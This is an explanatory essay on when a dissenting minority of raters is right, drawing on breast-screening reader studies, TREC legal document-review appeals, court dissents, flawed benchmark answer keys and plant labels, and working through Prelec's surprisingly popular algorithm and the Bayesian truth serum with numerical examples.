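In Oslo, four radiologists independently read the images of each of 24,301 women, so their readings show what a real majority would have missed. Two radiologists read ordinary mammograms, one of them with software that marked suspicious areas. The other two also had tomosynthesis, which shows the breast in thin layers. *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis* (Skaane, Østerås and colleagues, 2023) reports that screening found 230 women with cancer, all confirmed by pathology. At least one radiologist had missed the cancer in 130 of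 them.

The study's tables show that in 32 of the 230 women (14%), only one of the four radiologists flagged the cancer. A majority vote would have missed all 32 cancers. In 30 of these cases, the lone reader had used tomosynthesis and so usually had better evidence than two of the other three readers. Radiologists later re-examined the ordinary mammograms of all 55 women whose cancers only tomosynthesis readers had found. They judged that about half of these cancers should have been caught on the ordinary mammograms, while nine were completely invisible on them.

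That explanation does not apply to the fourth radiologist, who also looked at tomosynthesis. The same reviewers concluded that both tomosynthesis readers should have caught 69 of the 71 cancers that only one of them found. In 20 cases, one reader had scored the cancer "probably malignant" or "malignant" while the other had scored the breast as normal. Haste may explain some of the misses. There were 28 star-shaped tumours that one tomosynthesis reader found and the other three radiologists missed. In 13 of these cases, the other tomosynthesis reader had spent less time on the images than readers typically spent on a healthy woman's images.

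The reviewers worked more than six years later and had all the information when they reached their final verdict, so hindsight probably made the tumours look more obvious. They also found signs that should have prompted action in 13 of 51 women who developed interval cancers after a normal screening result.

Four readers also produced many false alarms. About 16% of the women screened, 3,794 in all, were flagged by at least one reader, and only 230 of these turned out to have cancer. The consensus meetings dismissed three quarters of the flagged women without further tests, so recalling every woman flagged by even one reader would have quadrupled Oslo's recalls.

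### How often arbitration overrules the right reader

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) asked 22 readers to arbitrate old cases from two London screening centres in pairs. The researchers knew which of the 45,602 women had gone on to have cancer within 39 months. Going by the study's percentages, the pairs correctly dismissed about 2,300 false alarms raised by the original human readers, but also overruled recalls of about 56 women who had cancer or would later develop it. At one centre, the pairs also reviewed recalls that both original readers had agreed on, so not all of the 56 women had been recalled by a lone reader.

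About 26 of these 56 cancers had been found at the original screening. The arbitrators around 2016 had recalled these women, but new arbitrators looking at the same images decided against recall. Whether a correct reader prevails therefore depends partly on who arbitrates. The other 30 or so cancers were found between screenings or at the next round, and some may not have been visible at the original screening.

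Other programmes seem to lose very few cancers at the consensus stage. In *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (2026), readers recommended a recall in 921 of 40,829 readings, and 236 of those were for women with cancer. Only two of the recommendations that consensus overruled were followed by a cancer diagnosis within two years. When readers flag only what looks clearly suspicious, there are fewer correct readers to overrule, but they may not report fainter signs.

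Warren and colleagues also had the pairs arbitrate cases in which Google's AI software replaced the second reader. (Several of the researchers work for Google.) The software recalled 3,124 women without cancer, and the arbitrators overruled it on 2,307 of them. They also overruled it on 93 women who had cancer or would develop it, including 52 whose cancer was found only at the next screening.

Warren and colleagues checked where the software had marked the images in the 93 cases. They knew the tumour's location in 84, and in 36 of those the software hadn't marked it. It had recalled the right woman because of the wrong spot, so the arbitrators had good reason to reject what it showed them, and those 36 cases shouldn't count as examples of a correct minority. Quinn and colleagues' figures count women rather than tumours, so some of their 680 correct lone recalls may have been lucky in the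 same way.

### When the lone reader is a program

The Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD compared cases flagged only by software with cases flagged only by one radiologist. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, found that recalled women were more likely to have cancer if the flag had come from the software. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that 22% of women recalled after a flag from the software alone had cancer, compared with 3.4% after a flag from one radiologist alone.

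Much of this gap comes from the consensus discussion. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the radiologists recalled 14.2% of the women whom one colleague had flagged but only 4.6% of those whom only the software had flagged. They presumably recalled the software's most convincing cases. Multiplying each recall rate by the share of recalled women who had cancer gives about one cancer per 100 lone flags from the software and one per 200 from a radiologist. By this measure, the software's lead is twofold rather than sixfold, though some of the women who weren't recalled may also have had cancer.

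In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), two readers and a program examined 15,356 mammograms. Only the program flagged 10 of the 115 cancers, nine of them invasive. To find those 10, the consensus meetings had to discuss 861 more cases and recall 149 more women.

Software can also look much more reliable than people if it flags only very suspicious cases. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) describes a German programme in which software alerted radiologists when they had passed a mammogram that it rated as highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and accepted about half of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Another 8,032 mammograms went to a consensus meeting even though the software had tagged them as normal, and only 20 of those women were diagnosed with cancer.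 The lone alert was right at least 9% of the time and the lone radiologist about 0.25% of the time, but radiologists could refer a woman on much weaker grounds than the software required for an alert.

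## When has the accepted label been wrong in law and science?

Later tests could often show whether the women in the breast-screening studies had cancer, but lawyers who sort documents for a lawsuit have no such test.

In civil litigation, each side can demand documents from the other. A company might have to hand over every email about a certain kind of deal, so someone must go through its emails and mark each one as relevant or not. Lawyers call this document review. They often hire reviewers to do it, but a senior lawyer has to certify to the court that the response is complete and correct.

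Reviewers often disagree. OrcaTec (2009) describes a 2006 test in which, for each of several demands, a second reviewer looked at 25 documents the first had marked relevant and 25 marked not relevant. The two reviewers agreed on about 76% of the documents.

### Appeals to a senior lawyer

That test was part of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs to compare search methods. From 2008, its Legal Track included an exercise with an appeals process. *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track* (Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2009) describes how it worked in its second year.

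The organisers invented a lawsuit with seven demands for documents and assigned a senior lawyer to each demand. Eleven teams from companies and universities searched 569,034 emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. A team could normally question each demand's lawyer for up to ten hours about what she considered relevant. It then submitted a list of every email it thought she would want.

To score the lists, the organisers drew a sample of documents for each demand and divided it into batches of about 500. Law students, practising lawyers and professional reviewers labelled the batches, with one person labelling each document. The teams then saw these labels and could appeal against any they thought were wrong, giving their reasons in writing. The senior lawyer made the final decision on each appeal, and a label nobody appealed against stood.

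In 2008, according to OrcaTec, the teams appealed 966 of 13,339 labels, or about 7%. For 2009, *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2012) reports 2,976 appeals in a sample of 49,285 documents, or 6%. The senior lawyers overturned the first label in 2,652 of these appeals (89%).

The table gives their 2009 figures for each demand.

| Subject of the demand | Labelled relevant | Overturned | Labelled not relevant | Overturned |
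|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Prepay" transactions | 603 | 363 (60%) | 5,605 | 101 (1.8%) |
| Deals under a certain accounting rule | 1,743 | 115 (7%) | 5,462 | 469 (8.6%) |
| Meeting financial forecasts | 131 | 69 (53%) | 5,296 | 186 (3.5%) |
| Keeping or destroying documents | 105 | 50 (48%) | 7,024 | 169 (2.4%) |
| Energy schedules and bids | 1,631 | 882 (54%) | 4,289 | 50 (1.2%) |
| Contacts with financial analysts | 235 | 50 (21%) | 6,860 | 0 |
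| Football and gambling on it | 938 | 23 (2.5%) | 7,377 | 125 (1.7%) |
| All seven | 5,386 | 1,552 (29%) | 41,913 | 1,100 (2.6%) |

A "relevant" label was about eleven times as likely to be overturned as a "not relevant" one. This doesn't show that the reviewers' main fault was marking too much as relevant, because 80% of the overturned "relevant" labels came from just two demands, those about prepay transactions and energy schedules. In the other five, about three quarters of the corrections were from "not relevant" to "relevant". The reviewers also missed many relevant documents, even though "not relevant" labels were rarely overturned. Of the 4,934 documents in the sample that ended up labeled "relevant", 22% had first been labeled "not relevant".

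Some labels were wrong because a reviewer misunderstood the task. One reviewer working on the prepay demand marked 64% of a batch as relevant, compared with an average of 9% in the other batches. Many of the documents had nothing to do with prepay transactions but might have suited another demand, such as the one about football. The organisers threw out the batch, and the published sample sizes suggest that the table also excludes it.

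The zero in the table is also misleading, since wrong labels can stand when no one challenges them. Two teams worked on the demand about financial analysts. One made no appeals, and the other challenged only a small part of the labels it disagreed with. Hedin and colleagues think many errors probably remain and consider the results for that demand unreliable.

### Why the challengers usually won

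The 89% success rate of the TREC teams' appeals measures something different from the rate in English breast screening, where a reader who recalled a woman against a colleague's judgement was right about one time in 21. A radiologist has to give an opinion on every woman, while the TREC teams chose which disagreements to take to the judge. Teams appealed against nothing in 5 of the 24 sets of results they submitted, and in others they challenged more than 90% of the labels that contradicted them. Among the sets with any appeals, the success rate ranged from 73% to 99%.

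The teams could also ask the judge in advance what she considered relevant and show her example documents. The reviewers worked from written guidelines based largely on her answers and could ask her questions too, but each of them had to review hundreds of documents, while a team could concentrate on the ones in dispute. In an appeal, only the team submitted a written argument.

*Overview of the TREC 2010 Legal Track* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2010) reports that some participants worried a senior lawyer might be swayed if she knew the first label and the one the team wanted. In 2010 the organisers therefore asked teams for only a list of disputed documents. The lawyers no longer knew the first label, the proposed alternative or whether anyone had appealed. They also received some documents that nobody had disputed, because experience with the financial analysts had shown that appeals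 alone could leave errors uncorrected.

That year, review companies also labelled 2,769 emails twice without linking the two readings. The labels matched for 91% of the emails, but most emails were plainly irrelevant and so easy to agree on. Of the 502 emails labelled "relevant" at least once, only 253 were labelled relevant both times. Both readings of an email came from the same company, and sometimes perhaps from the same person, so some reviewers may have contradicted themselves.

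A vote among the teams wouldn't have been a good substitute for the senior lawyer. Four teams searched for emails about prepay transactions in 2009. Between them they selected 6,063 different emails, but all four agreed on only 101. After the appeals, Hedin and colleagues estimated that the University of Waterloo's team had found 78% of the relevant emails and that 91% of its selections were relevant. The other three teams had found between 17% and 49% of the relevant emails. In a majority vote, these three weaker teams would have overruled Waterloo whenever they agreed with each other against it.

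Waterloo's appeals helped produce this result. It challenged 95% of the labels it disagreed with and won almost every time. The University of Pittsburgh challenged none, so any wrong labels could still count against it. But Waterloo's selections had also overlapped most with the first reviewers' "relevant" labels, so its lead can't be entirely due to the appeals.

### Opinion or error?

The senior lawyer's decisions show whose view prevailed, but not whether the reviewer had made a mistake or just had a different opinion about a borderline document. Some lawyers have argued that relevance is too subjective for any reference standard for document review to be possible, citing how often reviewers disagree. In one earlier study that Grossman and Cormack discuss, seven teams reviewed the same documents, and each pair of teams agreed on between 66% and 85% of them.

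Grossman and Cormack tested this argument with a game. They showed eleven people, mostly well-known lawyers and judges, 25 drawings of the letter T and asked them to judge, without a ruler, which were taller than they were wide. The players gave nine different sets of answers, and agreement between pairs ranged from 12% to 100%. Every T had a correct answer, because its height and width differed by more than 5%, but the players' accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%. Raters can therefore disagree even when a question has an objectively correct answer.

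According to the published answers, a majority vote would have been right about 22 of the 25 shapes, or 88%, compared with 75% for the average player. Its three mistakes would all have been tall Ts, which minorities of five, five and three players had spotted. The players also disagreed on 19 other shapes, and on those the minority was wrong.

Only two players were in the correct minority all three times. One had an accuracy of 72%. The other had the lowest accuracy, 48%, and was right about these shapes because they had called 22 of the 25 tall.

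A document's relevance can't be measured directly, so Grossman and Cormack reread a random sample of about 620 documents whose labels the senior lawyers had overturned in 2009. They compared each document with the demand and the lawyer's written guidelines, and marked it as clearly relevant, clearly not relevant or arguable. Few were arguable, although Grossman and Cormack had expected most to be.

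| First label and final label | Senior lawyer clearly right | Arguable | Senior lawyer clearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not relevant, changed to relevant | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Relevant, changed to not relevant | 89% | 3% | 8% |

In response to the demand about destroying documents, the first reviewer wrongly labelled one email irrelevant, though it plainly referred to shredding documents, and another relevant, though it only used the phrase "rip it to shreds" figuratively. A third email discussed deleting redundant copies of a list, and it wasn't clear whether the guidelines counted that as destruction. For the demand about football, a first reviewer wrongly labelled an email about baseball as relevant, even though the guidelines ruled out other sports.

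Grossman and Cormack found that the overruled reviewer was clearly right in roughly 6% of the sampled cases. The share was highest, at 28%, for football documents that the lawyer had relabeled from relevant to not relevant, although that group contained only 23 documents.

Neither Grossman nor Cormack was independent of the exercise, an obvious weakness in the study that they acknowledge. Grossman had been the senior lawyer for the demand about destroying documents, and Cormack had taken part in the 2009 competition. They published the documents so that others could check their judgements. They looked only at labels that somebody had challenged and a lawyer had overturned, so the results don't show how often undisputed labels are wrong.

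A further test shows that a senior lawyer's own decisions can be unstable. Grossman had been the final authority on the labels, with no appeal. Cormack had checked about 99 of her decisions to overturn a label, and had found nine of the documents arguable and one decision clearly wrong. Grossman reviewed these ten documents again without being told what anyone had decided. She confirmed her original decision on five, called two arguable and reversed herself on three, each time agreeing with the reviewer she had overruled. Her usual error rate must have been much lower, because these were the most doubtful documents in the sample.

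A senior lawyer with final authority over relevance can still be wrong if she misreads an email or breaks her own guidelines. Grossman and Cormack counted only clear departures of this kind as errors. If she reads a demand narrowly, she is not making a mistake that a reviewer could correct. Cormack and colleagues accept that relevance is partly subjective and that two lawyers may read the same demand differently. In a real case, though, only the interpretation of the client's lawyers matters to the hired reviewers, and it may depend on strategy as well as on the words of the demand.

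### When a dissenting judge prevails

Dissenting judges have even less to appeal to. In 1896 Justice Harlan was the only US Supreme Court justice to oppose racial segregation on trains in *Plessy v. Ferguson*. The Court rejected segregation in public schools in *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954, and lawyers now treat Harlan's dissent as a classic example of being right too early.

Most people would say that Harlan was already right in 1896, rather than only from 1954. But that is a moral and constitutional judgement, and no later test confirmed it the way a biopsy confirms a cancer. If "right" means only "later adopted", a dissenter can be right temporarily. In 1968 two justices argued in dissent in *Maryland v. Wirtz* that Congress could not impose federal wage rules on state schools and hospitals. The Court adopted their position in 1976, but abandoned it in 1985 and has not returned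 to it.

### Answer keys written by experts

Scientific questions often have answers that don't depend on who is in charge, but expert-written answer keys can still contain many mistakes because checking a hard question properly takes a long time.

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of about 2,500 difficult questions that experts wrote to test AI models. In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, checked the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions against the scientific literature, using an AI research tool and human experts. It concluded that published evidence directly contradicted about 29% of the answers.

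The answer key for one question gave oganesson as the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. Oganesson is an artificial element, and physicists have made only a few atoms of it. FutureHouse objected that, according to published theoretical predictions, oganesson would be a solid and wouldn't behave like a noble gas. Readers can look up these predictions themselves, but nobody has made enough oganesson to confirm them by observation.

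The exam's creators probably made the problem worse by selecting questions that leading models couldn't answer. A question with a wrong key passes that test easily, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys and models correctly answer 80% of the others. Out of 100 submissions, 19 sound questions survive along with all five faulty ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%. Human reviewers could have removed the faulty questions, but their instructions didn't require them to verify an explanation fully if that would take more than five minutes.

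The exam's creators partly reproduced FutureHouse's finding and said they hoped to keep revising the questions. FutureHouse's figure isn't comparable to the success rate of the TREC appeals, because FutureHouse audited answers whether or not anybody had objected to them, while the TREC teams chose what to appeal. So the remaining 71% of answers can't be counted as failed challenges, as the 11% of appeals that failed can.

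Mathematics offers the firmest way to settle a dispute, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on its author's reputation, but someone still has to look for the error. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published a correction that addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems it uses to test models. This figure counts faulty problems rather than objections, so it doesn't show what share of challenges failed. It also doesn't mean that 42% of the answers were false, since a problem can be faulty because its wording is ambiguous.

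GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, was checked for such errors before its release in 2023. One expert wrote each question, and a second expert in the same field answered it and suggested improvements. The writer then revised the question, and a third expert answered the new version. Three skilled people from other fields also tried to answer it, with unrestricted access to the web.

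The experts who checked the questions agreed with the answer key only 65% of the time. After seeing the writer's explanation, some admitted to a clear mistake, and discounting those mistakes raised their accuracy to 74%. By this count, at least a quarter of their disagreements with the key were their own errors. The rest may be due to wrong keys, or to questions too specialised for the expert who checked them. An expert may also give in too easily to a confident explanation, as a radiologist may to a senior colleague.

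The people from other fields were right only 34% of the time, although they spent more than half an hour on a typical question. GPQA treated their failure as a sign that a question was difficult, not as evidence against the key. GPQA Diamond, the best-known part of the set, was meant to contain questions that both checking experts answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong, so a majority vote among those non-experts would have failed on such questions by design.

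### Plants with the wrong name

Museums and botanical gardens keep millions of dried plants, each labelled with a species name. Later visitors tend to rely on the name, and databases copy it. *Widespread mistaken identity in tropical plant collections* (Goodwin et al., 2015) examined how often these names were wrong.

A specialist study of *Aframomum*, a group of African plants in the ginger family, revised the names of about 4,500 specimens. Before this revision, at least 58% carried a wrong name, an outdated name or no species name. The 58% includes some names that weren't botanists' mistakes, because a name can go out of date when specialists redraw the boundary between two species.

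Botanists often divide one plant into several specimens and send them to different collections, so the names can be compared without knowing which is right. In a second comparison, Goodwin and colleagues found that 29% of the divided plants they examined in another group, a family of tropical trees, had different names in different collections. At least one name for each of these plants must be wrong or out of date. The most common name could be the wrong one, particularly if several collections copied it from the same source.

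In this case, a specialist usually overturns the common label, much as a senior lawyer might overrule a reviewer. But another botanist can compare the specimen with the original one that defines the species, or test its DNA, and may conclude that the specialist was wrong. A reviewer who disagrees with a senior lawyer about how broadly to read a demand can point to a line in the email that she overlooked, but he has no comparable way to show that her reading is wrong, because her reading is what the label is supposed to record. Most scientific disputes are also settled on whatever evidence is easy enough to collect, so an answer may rest on one published paper until someone checks the proof or repeats the experiment.

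## How does the surprisingly popular algorithm find a correct minority?

Biopsies, senior lawyers and published measurements can show that a minority was right, but most labels never get such a check. Prelec and colleagues proposed finding a correct minority from the raters' own replies, by asking each rater one extra question.

Each rater gives her own answer and estimates what percentage of the other raters will give each answer, which is her *vote prediction*. The organiser averages the predictions and compares them with the actual votes. The algorithm selects the *surprisingly popular answer*, the one that gets more votes than the raters predicted. Suppose 30% of radiologists report a fracture on an X-ray, but the average prediction across all the radiologists was 15%. The algorithm then labels the X-ray "fracture", even though 70% voted against it.

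The algorithm is based on the idea that people who know something unusual often know that it is unusual. Someone who knows that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania can guess that many others will say Philadelphia, while someone who believes it is Philadelphia has less reason to expect disagreement. When Prelec and colleagues asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital, those who said yes thought almost everyone would agree with them, and those who said no expected to be outnumbered. Both groups therefore predicted many "yes" votes, but fewer people said yes than predicted.

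### The Philadelphia question

Prelec and colleagues also built a simple model of this question with two possible worlds, one in which Philadelphia is the capital and one in which it isn't. Everyone starts out thinking there is a 7/12 chance that it is, because it is a large and famous city. Everyone also knows that 20/21 of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 2/3 would if it weren't, but they don't know which world they are in.

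A person's own inclination is a clue, because a "yes" is more common in the world where "yes" is correct. By Bayes' rule, someone who votes yes should believe in "yes" with probability

(7/12 × 20/21) / (7/12 × 20/21 + 5/12 × 2/3) = 2/3,

and someone who votes no should believe in "no" with probability

(5/12 × 1/3) / (5/12 × 1/3 + 7/12 × 1/21) = 5/6.

To predict the share of "yes" votes, each person averages the shares in the two worlds, weighted by how likely she thinks each world is:

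- A "yes" voter predicts 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7, or about 86%.
- A "no" voter predicts 1/6 × 20/21 + 5/6 × 2/3 = 5/7, or about 71%.

Philadelphia isn't the capital of Pennsylvania, but two thirds of the people vote "yes". Those who vote "yes" predict that 6/7 of the people will do so, and those who vote "no" predict 5/7. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore 2/3 × 6/7 + 1/3 × 5/7 = 17/21, or about 81%, but "yes" gets only 67% of the votes. "No" gets 33% when the average prediction was about 19%, so the algorithm picks "no", which is correct.

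The same calculation also selects the majority answer when the majority is right, so the method doesn't just favour minorities. If Philadelphia were the capital, 95% of people would vote yes, and the average prediction of the yes vote would be 85%. The algorithm would select "yes" because it received more votes than people predicted.

With these numbers, "yes" wins only if it gets more than 5/6 of the votes. The predictions in effect replace the usual threshold of one half with one that suits the question. McCoy (2018), in *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd*, gives a medical example of why this can be necessary. Suppose doctors are cautious, so that 65% of them call a certain tumour malignant when it is benign and 90% when it is malignant. A majority says "malignant" either way, so only the size of the majority helps to distinguish the two cases. Predictions from doctors who know these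 tendencies fall between 65% and 90%, so the organiser can tell the cases apart without knowing the tendencies herself.

### Why votes and confidence aren't enough

Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. The model of this question assumes that people start out thinking there is only a 1/3 chance of this, and that 2/3 of them vote yes if it is the capital and 1/6 if it isn't. Bayes' rule gives the same confidences as before, but different predictions.

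| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who vote yes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of "yes" voters | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of "no" voters | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| "Yes" share predicted by "yes" voters | 6/7 | 1/2 |
| "Yes" share predicted by "no" voters | 5/7 | 1/4 |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

An organiser who looks only at votes and confidence can't distinguish these two questions. However she weights the votes, and whether she trusts the most or the least confident people, her rule must give the same answer to both questions, so it gets one wrong. The predictions do distinguish the questions, because they depend on how people would have voted if the other answer had been true.

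Prelec and colleagues prove that this result doesn't depend on the chosen numbers. For any answer, they show how to construct a world in which that answer is correct and the votes and confidences stay the same. To find the starting probability that the answer needs in that world, they divide each group's share of the votes by the probability the group assigns to the answer, add the results, and divide one by the total.

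For "yes", the two groups contribute 2/3 ÷ 2/3 = 1 and 1/3 ÷ 1/6 = 2, for a total of 3, so "yes" needs a starting probability of 1/3, as in the Columbia example. For "no", they contribute 2/3 ÷ 1/3 = 2 and 1/3 ÷ 5/6 = 2/5, for a total of 12/5, so "no" needs a starting probability of 5/12, as in the Philadelphia example. The recipe fails only if one group is certain that the chosen answer is wrong. Ideal reasoners are never certain of something false, so their certainty would settle the question, but real people are sometimes certain and wrong.

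The theorem only rules out a guarantee, so weighting votes by confidence can still help in practice.

### What the method guarantees

For questions with two possible answers, Prelec and colleagues prove that the correct answer always gets more votes than people predict, provided that not everyone votes for it and several other assumptions hold. The proof has two steps.

People vote for an answer when their evidence makes it likely enough, so an answer gets a larger share of the votes in the world where it is true than in the world where it is false. Each person predicts the vote share by averaging the shares in the two worlds, weighted by how likely they think each world is. The correct answer's actual share is the higher of the two, so nobody predicts more than that, and anyone who isn't certain of the truth predicts less. The average prediction is therefore too low.

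The theorem assumes infinitely many honest respondents who apply Bayes' rule perfectly, start from the same probabilities, and know how people would vote in each possible world. It also assumes that, given the truth, each person's private evidence is independent of everyone else's. The method can go wrong when these assumptions fail.

Small panels are the most obvious problem for labelling. Suppose five people from the Philadelphia model vote. If even one of them says no, "no" is surprisingly popular, because the 80% who say yes fall short of the average prediction of 83%. When exactly one person says no, that answer is correct only about 55% of the time. If Philadelphia isn't the capital, the method would be right 87% of the time and a majority vote 21% of the time. If it is the capital, the method would be right 78% of the time and a majority vote almost always. The method is therefore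 better on average (82% against 67%), but it sometimes overturns a correct majority. *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information* (2023) shows that for small groups whose members differ in expertise, no rule can completely avoid such losses, even if it uses members' predictions of the vote.

The algorithm also favors dissenters when they share a habit that their colleagues don't know about. Suppose a new course has taught 20% of radiologists to mistake a harmless line for a fracture. They correctly predict that 20% of the panel will report a fracture, but the others, who haven't heard of the course, predict 5%. The average prediction is 8%, so "fracture" is surprisingly popular and the algorithm chooses it, although it is wrong. The theorem excludes this case because it assumes that everyone knows how the votes would split.

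Predictions can't correct evidence that misleads everyone. If a harmless shadow looks exactly like a fracture, the votes and predictions will be the same as for a real one. Prelec and colleagues therefore promise only the best answer given the available evidence. They suggest making this explicit in the question, for example by asking whether a large rise in global temperature is more likely than not "given current evidence".

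Other researchers have questioned how widely the guarantee applies. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) says the guarantee covers a narrow set of situations, and proposes asking people how probable an answer is and what probability they think the average person will give. *Beyond Majority Voting*, a 2025 paper about combining the answers of language models, proves that under its assumptions a majority vote does better on average than the surprisingly popular answer.

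### When everyone votes the same way

Prelec and colleagues' condition about unanimity matters for rare findings. In the earlier example, five radiologists all thought they saw a fracture but voted "no fracture" because fractures are rare. They would have voted the same way if they hadn't thought they saw one. Everyone can predict a unanimous "no fracture" vote, so no answer is surprisingly popular.

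The theorem allows the organiser to fix this by lowering the threshold for a vote. Suppose the organiser asks radiologists to report a fracture whenever they think its probability is above 20%. As before, 10% of X-rays show a fracture, and each radiologist's impression is right 80% of the time. A radiologist who thinks she sees a fracture now reports it, because she puts the probability at 31%. In a large panel, 80% would report a real fracture, against an average prediction of 35%. If there were no fracture, 20% would report one, against an average prediction of 25%. The surprisingly popular answer is right in both cases.

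*Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (Schoenebeck and Tao, 2021) uses a similar idea in a questionnaire about hiring a professor. Voters can say that an interview made them "more inclined" to accept the candidate than before, even if they would still reject her. The organiser then learns what each interview revealed, which a yes or no answer might hide.

### Questions with more than two answers

With three or more options, several answers can be more popular than people predict, so the simple rule doesn't always pick a single answer. Suppose doctors see a white patch on an X-ray. They initially think there is a 60% chance that it is an infection, a 20% chance that it is fluid and a 20% chance that it is a tumour. The table shows how they would vote in each case, and what votes they would predict on average if it were a tumour.

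| Vote | If infection | If fluid | If tumour (actual) | Average prediction | Normalised vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | 85% | 45% | 40% | 62% | 0.59 |
| Fluid | 10% | 50% | 30% | 25% | 1.36 |
| Tumour | 5% | 5% | 30% | 13% | 3.00 |

Both "fluid" and "tumour" get more votes than predicted. To choose between them, Prelec and colleagues calculate a *prediction-normalised vote* for each answer k:

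V(k) = xₖ × Σᵢ (pᵢ|ₖ / pₖ|ᵢ).

Here xₖ is the share of people who vote for k, and pᵢ|ₖ is the share of votes that people who chose k predict for answer i. The sum runs over every answer, including k itself. In the example, "tumour" voters predict 54% for infection, while "infection" voters predict 7.9% for a tumour. The ratio of these two numbers adds 6.8 to the sum. The same comparison with "fluid" voters adds 2.2, and comparing "tumour" with itself adds 1. The total is 10, and multiplying it by 30% gives 3.

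In the model, the sum equals one divided by the share of votes that people would have expected for k before anyone looked at the X-ray. For "tumour", that share was 10%. So V(k) measures how many times more common a vote for k is than normal, and the organiser can calculate it without knowing the normal share.

The correct answer gets the highest normalised vote if the people who choose each answer think it more probable than everyone else does. This condition can fail in odd cases. Suppose people who vote for A think A is 40% likely, and people who vote for B think B is 55% likely and A 45%. If A is correct, the B voters were closer to the truth because they gave A a higher probability, but the calculation wrongly favours B.

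The correct answer can even be one that nobody votes for. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair, biased two to one towards heads, or biased two to one towards tails. Each person sees a different toss. Those who see heads think a bias towards heads is most likely, and those who see tails think a bias towards tails is most likely. If the coin is fair, the votes split about evenly between the two biases, and nobody votes for "fair".

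Prelec and colleagues show that the organiser can still find the answer if people report the toss they saw, their predictions and the probability they assign to each coin. She can use the probabilities and predictions to calculate how often each coin should land heads, then pick the coin that matches the reported tosses. The equivalent for an X-ray would be to ask radiologists separately what they see and what they think it means.

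Rankings are harder because there are so many possible answers. Five options can be ordered 120 ways, and nobody could sensibly predict each order's share of the votes. Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, therefore ask people for only part of a ranking and a limited prediction.

### What if the predictions are bad?

People don't need to make exactly the predictions that Bayes' rule requires. They might ignore the less likely world and predict the votes in the one they believe in. In the Philadelphia example, "yes" voters would then predict 95% "yes" votes and "no" voters would predict 67%. The average prediction would be 86% instead of 81%, and "no" would still win.

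Other people may find the second question too hard and answer 50:50. If everyone does this, the surprisingly popular answer is always the majority's. If only some do, the result moves towards that of a majority vote. In the Philadelphia example, the method would still find the right answer as long as fewer than 46% of people, spread evenly across both groups, answered 50:50.

It is more damaging if the correct minority doesn't realise it is a minority, which can happen because experts may assume that everyone knows what they know. If the "no" voters predicted that fewer than 29% of people would say yes, the average prediction would fall below 67% and the wrong answer would win. A radiologist who spots a faint fracture therefore makes the correct answer more likely to win if she recognises how easy the fracture is to miss.

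Predictions also give people a new way to cheat. Someone who wants "yes" to win can vote yes and predict that nobody else will, which makes the other "yes" votes look more surprising. If a quarter of the "yes" voters in the Philadelphia example did this, the average prediction would drop to exactly 67% and the two answers would tie. If more than a quarter did, "yes" would win.

### Rewarding honest answers

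The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Dražen Prelec published in 2004, discourages this kind of cheating by paying people according to a score. A person who gives answer k receives

log(xₖ / gₖ) + α Σᵢ xᵢ log(yᵢ / xᵢ).

Here xᵢ is the actual share of people who give answer i, yᵢ is the share that this person predicted, and gᵢ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for that answer. The organiser chooses α, a positive number that sets the weight of the second part.

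The first part rewards people whose answer is more common than others predicted. The second part rewards accurate predictions. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

In the Philadelphia example, the first part of the score, using natural logarithms, is 0.62 for "no" voters and −0.19 for "yes" voters. The correct minority does better, whereas an agreement score would have penalised it. But the score doesn't reward dissent in itself. On the Columbia question, the "no" voters are also a minority, but they are wrong and get −0.54.

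Voters don't know in advance which answer will be surprisingly popular, but each still expects the highest score from answering honestly. In the Philadelphia example, a "yes" voter expects about 0.01 from the first part of her score if she says yes and −0.55 if she says no. A "no" voter expects 0.32 for saying no and −0.14 for saying yes. Each person treats her own view as evidence of what others think. She therefore expects more people to share it than the average person expects, so she expects it to be surprisingly popular. Lying about predictions also lowers a voter's score. With α = 1, a "yes" voter who predicts only 1% for "yes" reduces the second part of her score from about −0.1 to −2.4.

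The total score also shows who was better informed. With α = 1, "no" voters in the Philadelphia example score 0.61 and "yes" voters score −0.31. The difference is the logarithm of 2.5, because "no" voters gave the truth a probability of 5/6 and "yes" voters gave it 1/3, a ratio of 2.5. Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities*, prove that under the model's assumptions the scores always rank people by the probability they gave the truth. An organiser could therefore use the scores to identify well-informed raters without an answer key.

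Those assumptions include a shared prior and an infinite population, though Cvitanić and colleagues expect their results to hold approximately for large groups. They list later schemes for small groups, including one by Witkowski and Parkes (2012) that works for questions with two answers.

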